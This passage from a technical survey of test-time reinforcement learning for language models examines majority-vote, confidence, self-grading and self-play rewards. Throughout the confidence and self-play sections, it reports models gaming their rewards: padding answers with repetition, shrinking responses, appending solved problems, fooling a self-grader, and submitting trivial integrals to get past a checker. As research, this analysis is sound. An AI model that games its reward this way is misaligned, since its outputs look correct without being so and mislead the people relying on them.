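$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the group's accuracy and average confidence. If confidence is the vote share, the hypothetical run has an error of about 60 points.

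None of the test-time experiments above appears to report this error for vote shares after training. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* comes closest, by comparing the average majority-vote reward with the share of correct responses. The two are equal on any question where the right answer wins the vote, so the gap between them comes entirely from wrong majorities. Over 20 steps, the gap grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the majority-vote run, but stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 in a second run that used the same problems with rewards based on the true answers. The majority-vote reward therefore caused most of the growth, at least in this short run.

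Overconfidence can also grow without majority voting. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on true answers and tested it on AIME 2024. The model's average predicted confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence error, which counts only the groups whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy improved. Predicted confidence differs from vote share, so these figures can't be compared directly with the gap above.

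Ma and colleagues attribute the effect to the training objective. Without a term that rewards variety, a model earns the highest average reward by putting all its probability on a correct response. That certainty carries over to similar questions, including some where the model's answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning with true answers therefore makes a model too sure of itself on new questions, but it never rewards a wrong answer on the questions it trains on. Majority voting sometimes rewards wrong answers on the training questions, which in test-time training are the ones the user needs answered.

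One way to restore the warning is to train the confidence estimates separately. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that adapts a model's confidence on unlabelled test questions. The method markedly improved calibration on a question set where earlier calibration training had transferred poorly, but it does not measure how much calibration TTRL destroys. A simpler precaution is to save the vote shares from before the first update. They still show which original answers were doubtful, but they are less informative about questions whose majority answer has since changed.

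## Rewards from confidence and from self-grading

Confidence rewards and self-grading also substitute for an answer key, but neither depends on agreement between responses. A confidence reward scores a response by how sure the model was of each token when writing it. In self-grading, the model reads its own response and judges whether it is right.

### Three measures of confidence

At every step of a response, the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, and a confident model puts nearly all of it on one token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compared three rewards based on this. Let p_t be the probabilities at step t, y_t the token drawn there, T the length of the response and V the size of the vocabulary. Then

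$$R_{\text{token}}=\frac1T\sum_{t}\sum_{v}p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

$$R_{\text{trajectory}}=\frac1T\sum_{t}\ln p_t(y_t)$$

$$R_{\text{certainty}}=-\frac1T\sum_{t}\frac1V\sum_{v}\ln\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$$

The token-entropy reward is the negative of the average entropy, so it reaches its maximum of zero when the model puts all its probability on one token at every step. Trajectory entropy, despite its name, is the average log-probability of the sampled tokens. Self-certainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution and the model's probabilities, so it grows as those probabilities become less uniform.

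Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and a response three tokens long:

| Step | Probabilities of A, B, C | Drawn | Entropy | Log-probability of drawn token | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | A | 0.64 | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | B | 0.72 | −0.94 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.11 | −0.02 | 1.98 |
| Average | | | 0.49 | −0.39 | 1.14 |

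The rewards are −0.49 for token entropy, −0.39 for trajectory entropy and 1.14 for self-certainty. The model is more confident at step 1 than at step 2 when measured by entropy, but less confident when measured by self-certainty. Self-certainty weights every token equally, so it depends heavily on exactly how small the probabilities of very unlikely tokens are, such as C at step 2. If the software had drawn A at step 2, the log-probability there would have been −0.51, but token entropy and self-certainty would have been the same because they don't depend on which token is drawn.

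None of these rewards takes the final answer into account. Suppose five rollouts for the restaurant bill reach 108 in hesitant, varied wording, and two reach 96 in short, fluent sentences. A vote rewards 108, but a confidence reward may favour the two rollouts that end on 96. The differences in confidence can be tiny, as when PaLM gave its rollouts about equal probabilities. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so scores that differ only in the third decimal place produce advantages as large as those from scores that differ by whole units.

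Confidence rewards also keep updating the model after voting rewards would have stopped. If eight rollouts all answer 96, voting produces no update, but the rollouts still differ in confidence, so GRPO continues to favour the most confident ones.

He and colleagues extend their sharpening analysis to these rewards. With trajectory entropy, the best policy after one idealised update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)^{\,1+\frac{1}{\beta T}}$$

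where β is the weight on the penalty for changing the model. With β = 0.005 and responses of 200 tokens, the exponent is 2, so a response that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. Their argument doesn't carry over directly to self-certainty, because an improbable response can also consist of steps at which the model's probabilities are far from uniform.

### Gains in training and at test time

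Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which puts self-certainty in place of the correctness reward in GRPO. They trained on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and tested on other questions, so this was ordinary training rather than test-time training. The scores for Qwen2.5-3B were:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
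|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Training on self-certainty gave slightly worse results on mathematics than the other two rewards, but it was the only reward that helped on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when the reward covers every token, the model learns habits, such as reasoning before writing code, that carry over to new tasks. Part of the improvement also comes from learning to respond to a prompt at all. Qwen2.5-1.5B initially produced repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on GSM8K, and after Intuitor it scored 71.1%.

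According to *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), Agarwal and colleagues were the first to study entropy minimisation for language models after their initial training. They tried it as a direct fine-tuning objective (EM-FT), as a reward (EM-RL) and as an adjustment made while the model answers (EM-INF). EM-INF isn't test-time training because it doesn't change the weights. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model using EM-INF matched or outperformed OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o on the SciCode benchmark, so some of the benefit of greater confidence is available without changing the weights.

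Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, did train at test time. Their method, RENT, uses token entropy as the reward and trains on the same questions it is tested on, except for GSM8K, which has a separate training set. All their models were instruction-tuned. They also trained each model with a reward of 1 for any answer in the required format, to see how much of the gain came from formatting. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they got:

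| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Correct format | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| Random | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 |
| Self-certainty | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 |
| Token entropy (RENT) | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

RENT gained more than the format reward on all four benchmarks, so better formatting can't explain all of its gain. Random rewards did almost exactly as well as the format reward, which fits the suspicion that they mainly improve formatting on this model. RENT clearly beat TTRL only on AIME 2024, by three problems out of 30. Prabhudesai and colleagues list five rollouts per question in their settings. If they also ran TTRL with five, its vote drew on far fewer responses than the 64 that Zuo and colleagues used.

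RENT's gain over the format reward alone was smaller for other models. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct rose from 83.4 to 88.2 with RENT and to 87.3 with the format reward alone. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly better on AIME 2024 with the format reward than with RENT.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also checked which tokens are useful for judging correctness. Confidence in the last part of a response tracked accuracy much better than confidence in the first part, but confidence in the final answer's own tokens tracked it poorly. The restaurant bill suggests why the answer's tokens are a poor guide. Once a response has written "80 + 16 =", the next token is almost certain to begin 96 because of the sum on the page, even though the response left out the appetizer several lines earlier.

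The RENT paper acknowledges that a model can be confidently wrong, that this can make the method "fail catastrophically", and that using it without safeguards could be dangerous. In the paper's defence, confidence and accuracy rose together in its runs, but that is an average over questions, so the model could still have become more confident in wrong answers to some of them.

### Very short answers and repeated text

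The easiest way for a model to raise a confidence reward depends on how the reward accounts for length. One of the rewards that He and colleagues tested is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an extra token can never raise the score. A response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each scores 0.37, while one of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each scores 0.60. Training on this reward pushed Qwen3-1.7B-Base towards very short responses. He and colleagues expect that dividing by length would reduce the problem.

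Dividing by length creates the opposite loophole. The three-token response in the toy example has an average entropy of 0.49. Adding 27 tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each lowers the average to 0.06, although the original three tokens are as uncertain as before. Repetition is an easy way to add such tokens, because a phrase becomes highly predictable after it has appeared several times. A response that ends on 96 and then repeats "The total is $96" fifty times would earn a better reward than one that stops. He and colleagues found that both token entropy and trajectory entropy led the model to pad its responses with repetition.

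In an example of this from *Co-rewarding*, Zhang and colleagues asked several trained models to simplify a nested fraction and add the numerator and denominator of the result, which gives 142. The model trained on entropy repeated itself until it reached the length limit. The model trained on majority votes correctly worked out 142 but gave 0 as its final answer, the same failure that Rahman and colleagues saw on science questions.

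A model can also raise its self-certainty score without answering better. Zhao and colleagues compared computing the score with the current model and with a fixed copy of the original model. With the fixed copy, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. The extra text was easy to predict and raised the score, so responses suddenly grew longer and accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model avoided this in their runs.

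The results don't settle which confidence reward is safest. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, entropy minimisation collapsed and self-certainty remained stable. *Co-rewarding* reports nearly the reverse for Qwen3-4B-Base trained on about 14,000 DAPO problems. The model's GSM8K score rose from 26.2 to 82.8 with entropy minimisation but only to 44.8 with self-certainty. Self-certainty also lowered its MATH-500 score from 71.2 to 68.4.

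### Base models against instruction-tuned models

*No Free Lunch* attributes some of this variation to how much the model has left to learn. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen models on MATH with each of the three rewards and tested them on MATH-500, GSM8K and AIME 2025. Base models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes below their starting scores. Qwen2.5-Math, which had been trained on far more mathematics, kept improving. Instruction-tuned models gained little or got worse.

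The early gain on MATH-500 came from Qwen2.5-3B getting better at formatting answers it could already find. In the first 20 steps, the number of correct answers in the right format rose from 260 to 288, while the number correct in any format barely changed, going from 291 to 289.

Zhang and colleagues report that the number of correct answers fell from 291 to 235 by step 40, but they appear to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers. The counts in the same row of their table add up to 261 right and 235 wrong, so the decline is about half as large as they state.

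They link the decline to words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which connect steps of reasoning or change its direction. A model is usually uncertain at such points, so a reward for certainty discourages these words. In Qwen3-1.7B's responses, the words' frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps of self-certainty training. On the restaurant bill, this would remove the sentence "But wait, there was also an appetizer", which might have corrected a response.

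Zhang and colleagues then tested whether initial uncertainty determines the gain. They blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, with a share r from the latter, and trained each blend on self-certainty. The base model began with an entropy of 0.81. Blends with r up to 0.15, whose entropy was at least 0.49, improved markedly. The blend with r = 0.2, whose entropy was 0.44, and the instruction-tuned model, at 0.38, gained little or nothing.

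Entropy plausibly indicates room for improvement, but the blends also differ in how well they follow instructions, so the test can't separate the two effects. He and colleagues object that high entropy doesn't generally predict success. In their majority-vote runs, Qwen2.5-1.5B started with higher entropy than a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning, but its reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 200, while the fine-tuned version's stayed above 0.8.

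RENT's gains on instruction-tuned models seem to contradict *No Free Lunch*. The relevant difference is that RENT trained models on the test questions themselves, while *No Free Lunch* did not. RENT's hardest mathematics benchmark was also AIME 2024, which some Qwen models may have partly memorised, while *No Free Lunch* used the newer AIME 2025. Running both kinds of training on the same recent questions would show how much each difference contributes.

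### From scoring responses to choosing a label

With self-grading, the model reads its finished response in a second pass and assigns the reward. Unlike confidence, which is a by-product of writing the response, grading can in principle catch a missing step. The idea predates TTRL and was the basis of the 2023 method of reinforcement learning by contemplation. Yuan and colleagues' *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) had a model score its own responses to instructions and then trained it to prefer those it had scored highly. Zhao and colleagues class this method with others that use the model itself for feedback. It trained a general assistant over several rounds, before the finished model was put to use.

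By 2026, researchers had brought self-grading into test-time training. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wu, Tan and colleagues) proposes SR-TTRL, which replaces the vote with "self-reflection". The method groups the rollouts by final answer, takes one representative from each group and summarises its main steps. The model then picks the most plausible candidate, and that candidate's answer becomes the pseudo-label.

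If 40 of 64 rollouts end on 96, 16 on 108 and 8 on 90, a vote makes 96 the label. In SR-TTRL, each answer enters the comparison once, so 96 gains no advantage from being more common. Seeing 96 and 108 side by side may also draw the model's attention to the appetizer, the only difference between them. But the model still chooses a single label, and a wrong choice rewards every rollout that ended on it.

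Wu and colleagues report that SR-TTRL raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2024 from 29.1 to 55.8, which is 9.1 points, or about three problems, higher than with TTRL. That implies a TTRL score of 46.7, the same score Zuo and colleagues reported for this model, although their run started from 26.9. Wu and colleagues may therefore have taken the baseline from the earlier paper instead of running TTRL themselves, and some of the 9.1 points could reflect different settings.

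### The Countdown experiment

He and colleagues tested self-grading on Countdown, a task where checking is much easier than solving. A player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 20 and a target of 55, one solution is 20 × 3 − 5. With four numbers, there are up to 7,680 ways to arrange the numbers, operations and brackets, and a solver may have to try many of them. Checking a proposed solution only requires doing three operations and confirming that it uses the given numbers.

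They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 such problems. The model wrote an expression, then judged it true or false using a prompt that listed what to check. They also describe a program that scores expressions exactly, but according to an appendix, the training reward was the model's own verdict. The results fit this, because the reward sometimes differed from the truth, which would not have happened if the program had set it.

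Reward accuracy dropped around step 200. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy exploiting the grader by producing expressions it wrongly accepted. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5, while the share of truly correct expressions kept rising. Both models ended with higher accuracy on new problems than the same models trained on trajectory entropy.

A reward accuracy just above 0.5 sounds close to guessing, and the recovery is weaker evidence of a good grader than it looks. A grader that accepts everything has a reward accuracy equal to the solver's own accuracy, so the figure would rise as the solver improved even if the grader never did. The rise in true accuracy is better evidence, because a grader that accepted everything would give every rollout the same reward, and GRPO would then change nothing. The grader must therefore have kept distinguishing some right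 expressions from wrong ones.

The model's ability to follow grading instructions made a large difference. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned only with a strict prompt, which told it to evaluate the given expression rather than look for its own, and to reject anything that wasn't a valid expression. It failed with a shorter prompt that listed four checks. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with both prompts, starting above 60% and finishing above 80%. Instruction tuning seems to help with self-grading, although in *No Free Lunch* it left little for confidence rewards to improve.

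He and colleagues classify this method as an external reward, alongside running code and checking formal proofs, because it relies on answers being easier to check than to find. But the model still does the grading, and it can make arithmetic mistakes or skip a check. The dip at step 200 shows that the policy can find such weaknesses. A grader that uses tools avoids many of them and provides outside evidence.

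### When a model can grade better than it can answer

Researchers call the difference between a model's ability to check an answer and its ability to produce one the generation–verification gap. A simple calculation gives the size of gap that training needs. Suppose a share c of the rollouts are right, and the grader accepts right ones with probability s and wrong ones with probability f. The average reward is cs + (1 − c)f, so the average advantage of a right rollout is

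$$s-\big[cs+(1-c)f\big]=(1-c)(s-f)$$

Training favours right answers whenever s is larger than f, even if the grader is quite poor. If the grader accepts 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the average update still favours right answers, though the signal is weak and noisy.

That calculation treats all wrong answers alike. On a single question, each answer has its own acceptance rate, and the outcome depends on which rate is highest. With the same idealised update as for voting, the odds of 108 against 96 change by a factor of

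$$e^{(a_{108}-a_{96})/\beta}$$

where a₁₀₈ and a₉₆ are the chances that the grader accepts each answer. Suppose they are 80% and 50%, with β = 2 as before. The factor is 1.16 per update. If 96 starts at 40% and 108 at 30%, then 108 takes the lead after two updates, whereas voting would usually have reinforced 96. A self-grader can therefore rescue a right answer from the minority, provided that it can spot the error.

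Now suppose the grader tends to overlook the appetizer just as the solver does, so it accepts 96 in 80% of cases and 108 in only 50%. The factor now favors 96, which overtakes 108 after five updates even if 108 starts at 60% and 96 at 30%. Majority voting would nearly always have protected the right answer here, so self-grading can do worse than voting when the solver and grader share a misconception. Both examples assume fixed acceptance rates, but these would change if the policy learned which wording the grader tends to accept.

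The model misread the question, so checking each line of the response wouldn't catch the mistake, because 80 + 16 = 96 is correct arithmetic. A grader could catch it by subtracting the $90 of food from $96, which leaves a tip of $6 instead of $18, but only if it reads the menu correctly this time.

Countdown leaves little room for such misconceptions. The prompt states the numbers, the target and the rules, and checking an answer takes different steps from searching for one. Self-grading is most likely to work on tasks like this, such as equations where the model can substitute a proposed solution back in. On a graduate-level science question, checking an answer often means solving the problem again with the same knowledge, so the gap between checking and solving may vanish.

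Neither the Countdown results nor SR-TTRL's overall gain isolates the questions where a shared misconception would do harm. A grader can score well on average because it does well on easy questions, where a vote would have been right anyway. A more telling test would take labelled questions on which the solver's most common answer is wrong, and compare how often the grader accepts that answer with how often it accepts the true one. If it accepts the wrong answer more often, self-grading will tend to reinforce the error it was meant to catch.

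## Self-play on the problem being solved

A model that can't reliably grade its answer to a hard question may still learn from easier ones. In test-time self-play, the model writes practice problems related to the question it has to answer (the target), tries to solve them, and trains on the results before returning to the target. For the restaurant bill, it might practise on a bill with only main courses, then one with an appetizer, then one with a tip.

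Self-play removes the most direct cause of lock-in. With majority voting on the bill problem, the model is rewarded for answering 96 every time 96 wins the vote. If the model trains only on practice problems, it gets no reward for its answer to the target problem, so a wrong majority answer can become more common only through habits the model picks up in practice. But the practice problems need correct answers too. In all the methods below, a model writes the problems, and the methods differ mainly in how they check solutions.

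### Practice that a computer can check

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes a test-time stage for the hardest problems, in which the system generates millions of variants of the theorem it is trying to prove. AlphaProof attempts the variants, the checker grades the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the successful approaches more likely. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of the four, including the competition's hardest, using days of computation.

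AlphaProof can't earn a reward for an invalid proof, however often it produces one. If it writes a variant of the problem that is false, it finds no proof and wastes some computation. The Lean checker also tests the proof of the target problem, so a failed run ends without a proof instead of with a confident wrong one. However, the checker can't confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem.

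In *LADDER*, Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) applied the idea to integrals, which a program can check numerically. They called their method, which involves no voting, Test-Time Reinforcement Learning a month before Zuo and colleagues published theirs under the same name. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 9,000 variants of old questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. This raised its score on the 20 questions of the 2025 qualifying exam from 50% to 73%. For each question the model still got wrong, they generated about 800 variants, trained on them for 100 steps, and then restored the earlier weights. The score rose to 90%, a gain of three to four questions.

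Their checker picks five random points between −10 and 10 and compares the change in the answer over a short interval around each with a numerical integral. For example, the integral of 1/(1 + x²) is arctan x. Between 0.95 and 1.05, the area under the curve 1/(1 + x²) is about 0.05, and arctan x rises by the same amount. A wrong answer such as x/(1 + x²) barely changes over that interval, so the checker rejects it. Early models got past the check by submitting trivial answers, such as the unsolved integral itself, and the researchers had to add filters against this.

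The 90% score isn't directly comparable with the 73%, because for the 90% a question counted as solved if any attempt during the 100 steps was right. This scoring is possible because the checker also works on the target. The fairer comparison is with the same model making 100 attempts without further training, which solved fewer questions. With such a checker, practice problems are also optional, and the TTT-Discover method trains directly on attempts at the target.

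*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses the same kind of grading for software, including in test-time training. A small Qwen coding model writes formal specifications, which state what a program must do, and then tries to write Rust programs that a verifier can prove correct. Another check ensures that each specification is valid. But a valid specification can still be too weak to be useful practice. For example, a specification for a sorting program might only require it to return a list of the same length, which a program could satisfy by returning its input unchanged.

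### Practice graded by the model's own program

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, tried to do without a checker for the target. Their method, TTSP, works on competitive programming problems and needs only a Python interpreter. It trains two small sets of added weights on top of a frozen Qwen3-8B, one for the setter, which writes practice problems, and one for the solver. Using a single set for both roles had produced conflicting updates. Each training step goes as follows:

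1. The setter reads the target and a few earlier practice problems with the solver's success rate on each. It proposes a new problem and writes a reference program that solves it.
2. The setter rewrites the problem statement to fit the program and adds test inputs. The interpreter runs the program on those inputs, and the outputs become the answer key.
3. The solver makes eight attempts at each of 16 new and 32 earlier practice problems, without seeing the reference programs. An attempt earns 1 if it passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.
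4. GRPO updates both sets of weights.

The interpreter ensures that the answer key matches the reference program's output. The grading is still partly internal, because it relies on the setter to write a program that solves the stated problem.

One target in the paper is to find, for each number in a list, the largest greatest common divisor of any group of K numbers from the list that includes it. For the list 4, 6, 12, 9 and K = 2, the answers are 4, 6, 6 and 3. The setter's first practice problem was to find the largest integer that divides at least K of the numbers. Another was to count how many numbers each divisor divides. A third was to find, for each number, its largest divisor that divides at least K numbers in the list. This third problem is equivalent to the target, because a number and any K − 1 others that share a divisor with it form a group the target allows. It therefore supplies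 the main idea of the solution.

The setter earns most when the solver succeeds half the time. If p is the solver's success rate on a practice problem, the setter's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

If the solver makes eight attempts at a problem, the setter earns 1 for four successes, 0.5 for two or six, and 0 for none or eight. A broken problem earns it −0.5. This reward favors problems the solver gets right about half the time, which suits GRPO because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all score the same. Filters also reject programs that always print the same output. A solver that gave the same answer to every problem would fail the hidden tests, so the collapse seen in majority-vote training can't earn a reward here.

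Yoshiyama and colleagues tested TTSP on 28 problems from LiveCodeBench, all released after Qwen3-8B's knowledge cutoff. They chose problems that the model solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. Each method submitted eight programs per problem, and a checker of varying strength then removed some wrong ones before scoring. The weakest accepted everything, while the strongest ran all the benchmark's tests. The comparison methods were:

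- plain sampling from the original model
- a majority vote among programs, based on whether they print the same outputs
- ACE, which keeps the weights fixed and revises a page of written advice for the model after every round of up to five attempts, based on how they did in the tests

TTSP had the highest average at every checker strength. With no checker, it raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points. The original model's success rates on each problem average 27%, which would put TTSP at about 62%. By the same figures, a perfect checker choosing from eight attempts by the original model would find a correct program on about 66% of the problems. TTSP therefore nearly made up for the missing checker, mostly on problems the original model could already solve occasionally.

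Voting explains part of the difference. The correct program's behaviour was the most common one on only ten of the 28 problems, and on those ten, voting did slightly better than TTSP. Where the correct behaviour came second, voting did much worse and TTSP overtook it. Where it ranked third or lower, voting failed, but TTSP still found some correct solutions. This is the best evidence that practice on related problems can overcome a wrong majority without any information about the target problem's answer.

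TTSP's scores also barely depended on the strength of the checker. With a perfect checker, a problem scores 100% if any of the eight programs is right. Without a checker, it scores the share that are right. The two averages can be nearly equal only if, on most problems, the eight programs are all right or all wrong. The scores don't show whether the wrong programs for a problem also behave alike. If they do, a user who sees eight matching programs can't tell whether they are right.

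### Reworded questions that still go to a vote

*TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model write its own practice questions but keeps the majority vote. For each test question, it finds the majority answer among 32 rollouts and asks the model to reword the question so that the answer stays the same. The model then trains in two ways. In one, each version of the question gets its own vote. In the other, rollouts from all versions enter a single vote, so the model learns to give the same answer however the question is worded.

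Rewording can help when a mistake depends on the wording, but not when the model misunderstands how tips work. If the model overlooks the appetizer only when it appears in a subordinate clause, other versions may mention it more plainly, and their rollouts could make 108 the most common answer in the pooled vote.

TTVS did better than the TTRL runs in the same paper on nearly every combination of eight models and four benchmarks. It also did better on a sample from DeepMath-103K, a newer set of problems that Bai and colleagues added to rule out memorised answers:

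| Model and questions | Before | TTRL | TTVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 64.0 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepMath sample | 53.2 | 62.8 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 51.0 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DeepMath sample | 44.1 | 46.6 | 49.0 |

TTVS's advantage over TTRL depends heavily on one setting. TTVS rewords a question only if its majority answer has between 12.5% and 87.5% of the votes. When Bai and colleagues changed the lower limit to 0 or to 25%, Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500 fell from 90.3 to about 86, roughly what TTRL reached with twice as many rollouts (86.9). They chose the limit that scored best on MATH-500, which requires an answer key that a test-time user doesn't have. TTVS also updates on the reworded questions, so it probably uses more rollouts per original question than TTRL, even though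 each update uses the same number.

The rewording step adds a new way for a wrong label to spread. The model sees the majority answer while it rewrites the question and is told to keep that answer valid. If 96 has won the vote, a version without the appetizer fits that instruction better than a faithful one, because 96 is its correct answer. Rollouts that solve that version correctly would then add votes for 96 to the pool. The prompt also tells the model to keep all the numbers and the meaning, but the only automatic check on a new version is its length. Bai and colleagues don't measure how often a reworded question has a different answer from the original.

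### Fixing the answer before making the question

*SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) applies to models that both read and generate images. The model first chooses a question and its answer, then produces an image that makes the answer true. For the restaurant bill, it could choose a total of $108 and then draw a menu with matching prices. This gives the model a label without having to solve the test question. The label can still be wrong if the image doesn't support the chosen answer, and the same model checks for that.

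SIMIT is only loosely related to the other methods because it fine-tunes the model on these examples instead of using reinforcement learning. Its results are still relevant to whether practice should change the weights at all. When Kaya and colleagues fine-tuned the model BAGEL-7B separately for each question, its scores on 17 benchmarks rose by an average of 1.7% relative to its starting scores. Placing the practice examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, raised scores by 7.0%. Fine-tuning on the examples for a whole test set raised them by 6.4%, compared with 0.6% for TTRL. Most of the improvement came on image captions and questions about pictures, and the score on the one benchmark of scientific diagrams rose by less than 2%. It is therefore unclear whether choosing the answer first would help with mathematics, where it is much harder to write a difficult problem around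 a given answer.

One of SIMIT's filters could also preserve a misconception. It discards practice examples for which the model has very little confidence in the intended answer, because the label may be wrong or the example too hard. But if the model firmly believes something false, it will have little confidence in the intended answers that contradict that belief, so the filter could discard the examples that would correct it.

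### Drift, shared errors and practice that does not transfer

Researchers have measured drift, the tendency of practice problems to move away from what the target requires. In the integration experiments, variants three levels removed from the original became trivial. Around 8% of the variants in one experiment were effectively unsolvable, and many others were harder than the problem they were meant to simplify. The example that Simonds and Yoshiyama print shows how easily this happens:

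$$\int\frac{x^2+1}{x^4+2x^2+1}\,dx \;\rightarrow\; \int\frac{x^2}{x^4+1}\,dx \;\rightarrow\; \int\frac{1}{x^2+1}\,dx \;\rightarrow\; \int\frac{1}{x^2}\,dx$$

The denominator of the first integral is (x² + 1)², so the fraction simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), and the answer is arctan x. The first "easier" variant is therefore much harder than the original, and the second is the original in simplified form. With an external checker, such mistakes mostly waste computation, because an unsolved problem produces no reward.

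The wording of TTSP's practice problems also drifted away from the target over the run, while the reference programs grew more varied. The setter's average reward stayed low because most of its problems were too easy, too hard or invalid, with a few good ones at each step. This did little visible harm, since most of the improvement on the targets came in the first ten of 50 steps and the scores then held steady. Similar wording is also only a rough guide to relevance, because a practice problem can teach a useful step without resembling the target.

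An error that the setter and the solver share would do more damage, though only an argument supports this so far. Suppose the setter writes a program to total restaurant bills, and the program skips the first item. If the problem statement tells the solver to add up every item, the answer key is wrong. Suppose four of the solver's eight programs also skip the first item. Those four pass the tests and get an advantage of +1, while the four correct programs get −1. The setter earns the maximum reward for the faulty problem because exactly half the attempts passed. TTSP can also reuse the problem in later steps until the solver passes more than 80% of the time, which here means until at least seven attempts in eight contain the mistake.

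If none of the solver's programs shared the error, all eight would fail and the solver's weights wouldn't change. The damage therefore requires the setter and solver to make the same mistakes, which is plausible when both are versions of the same model. Writing the statement from the finished program should make mismatches rarer. Yoshiyama and colleagues warn that a setter can learn to exploit its reward, but they count crashes, timeouts and duplicate tests, not wrong answer keys. People or a stronger model could compare a sample of statements with their programs to estimate how common mismatches are.

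Practice can also fail to help with the target. On the nine problems that Qwen3-8B originally solved at most 10% of the time, TTSP gained almost nothing. In the integration experiments, the model that had skipped the earlier training on 9,000 variants gained nothing from test-time practice. After 100 steps, it still couldn't solve any of the questions that the trained version had gained. The reason for these failures is less certain. Yoshiyama and colleagues argue that the setter can't create practice problems that lead to a solution the model almost never produces. Their plots of practice scores either average over all targets or follow a single one, so they don't show whether the solver failed to master the practice problems for the nine hard targets or mastered them without improving on the targets.

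It is also unclear how much of TTSP's 35-point gain depends on the practice being related to the target. None of the three comparison methods changes the model's weights, and reinforcement learning on any set of programming problems might make Qwen3-8B more careful or consistent. A run that practised on unrelated problems for the same number of steps would measure that effect.

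## Whether Goodhart's law explains the failure

Agreement, confidence and self-grading all stand in for a correctness check that nobody can run, so Goodhart's law is the obvious explanation to consider when they fail. Its popular form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 version is more specific: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) points out that Goodhart meant real patterns that depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected, not spurious ones.

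Goodhart's law can explain a failure only if optimisation destroyed a real regularity. Huang and colleagues found such a regularity in models not yet trained to agree with themselves, where answers with a larger vote share were more often right.

### The argument step by step

The case for blaming Goodhart's law has five steps:

1. Training rewards agreement in place of correctness.
2. In the starting model, agreement and correctness go together.
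3. Training moves the model to a state where they come apart.
4. The model also produces the labels, so the target moves with the model.
5. The reward can therefore reach its maximum while accuracy falls.

Step 1 is true by design for majority voting, and for confidence rewards if "agreement" is replaced with "confidence". It is false for practice graded by a proof checker. Simple arithmetic can check step 5. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 60% of a benchmark's questions, and 60% of its rollouts on those questions give that answer. On the other 40% of questions, 40% of rollouts give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one, as with 96 and 108 on the restaurant bill. With many rollouts, the average reward is the average vote share of the most common answer.

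| State of the model | Average reward | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.52 | 48% |
| Certain of its original favourite on every question | 1 | 60% |
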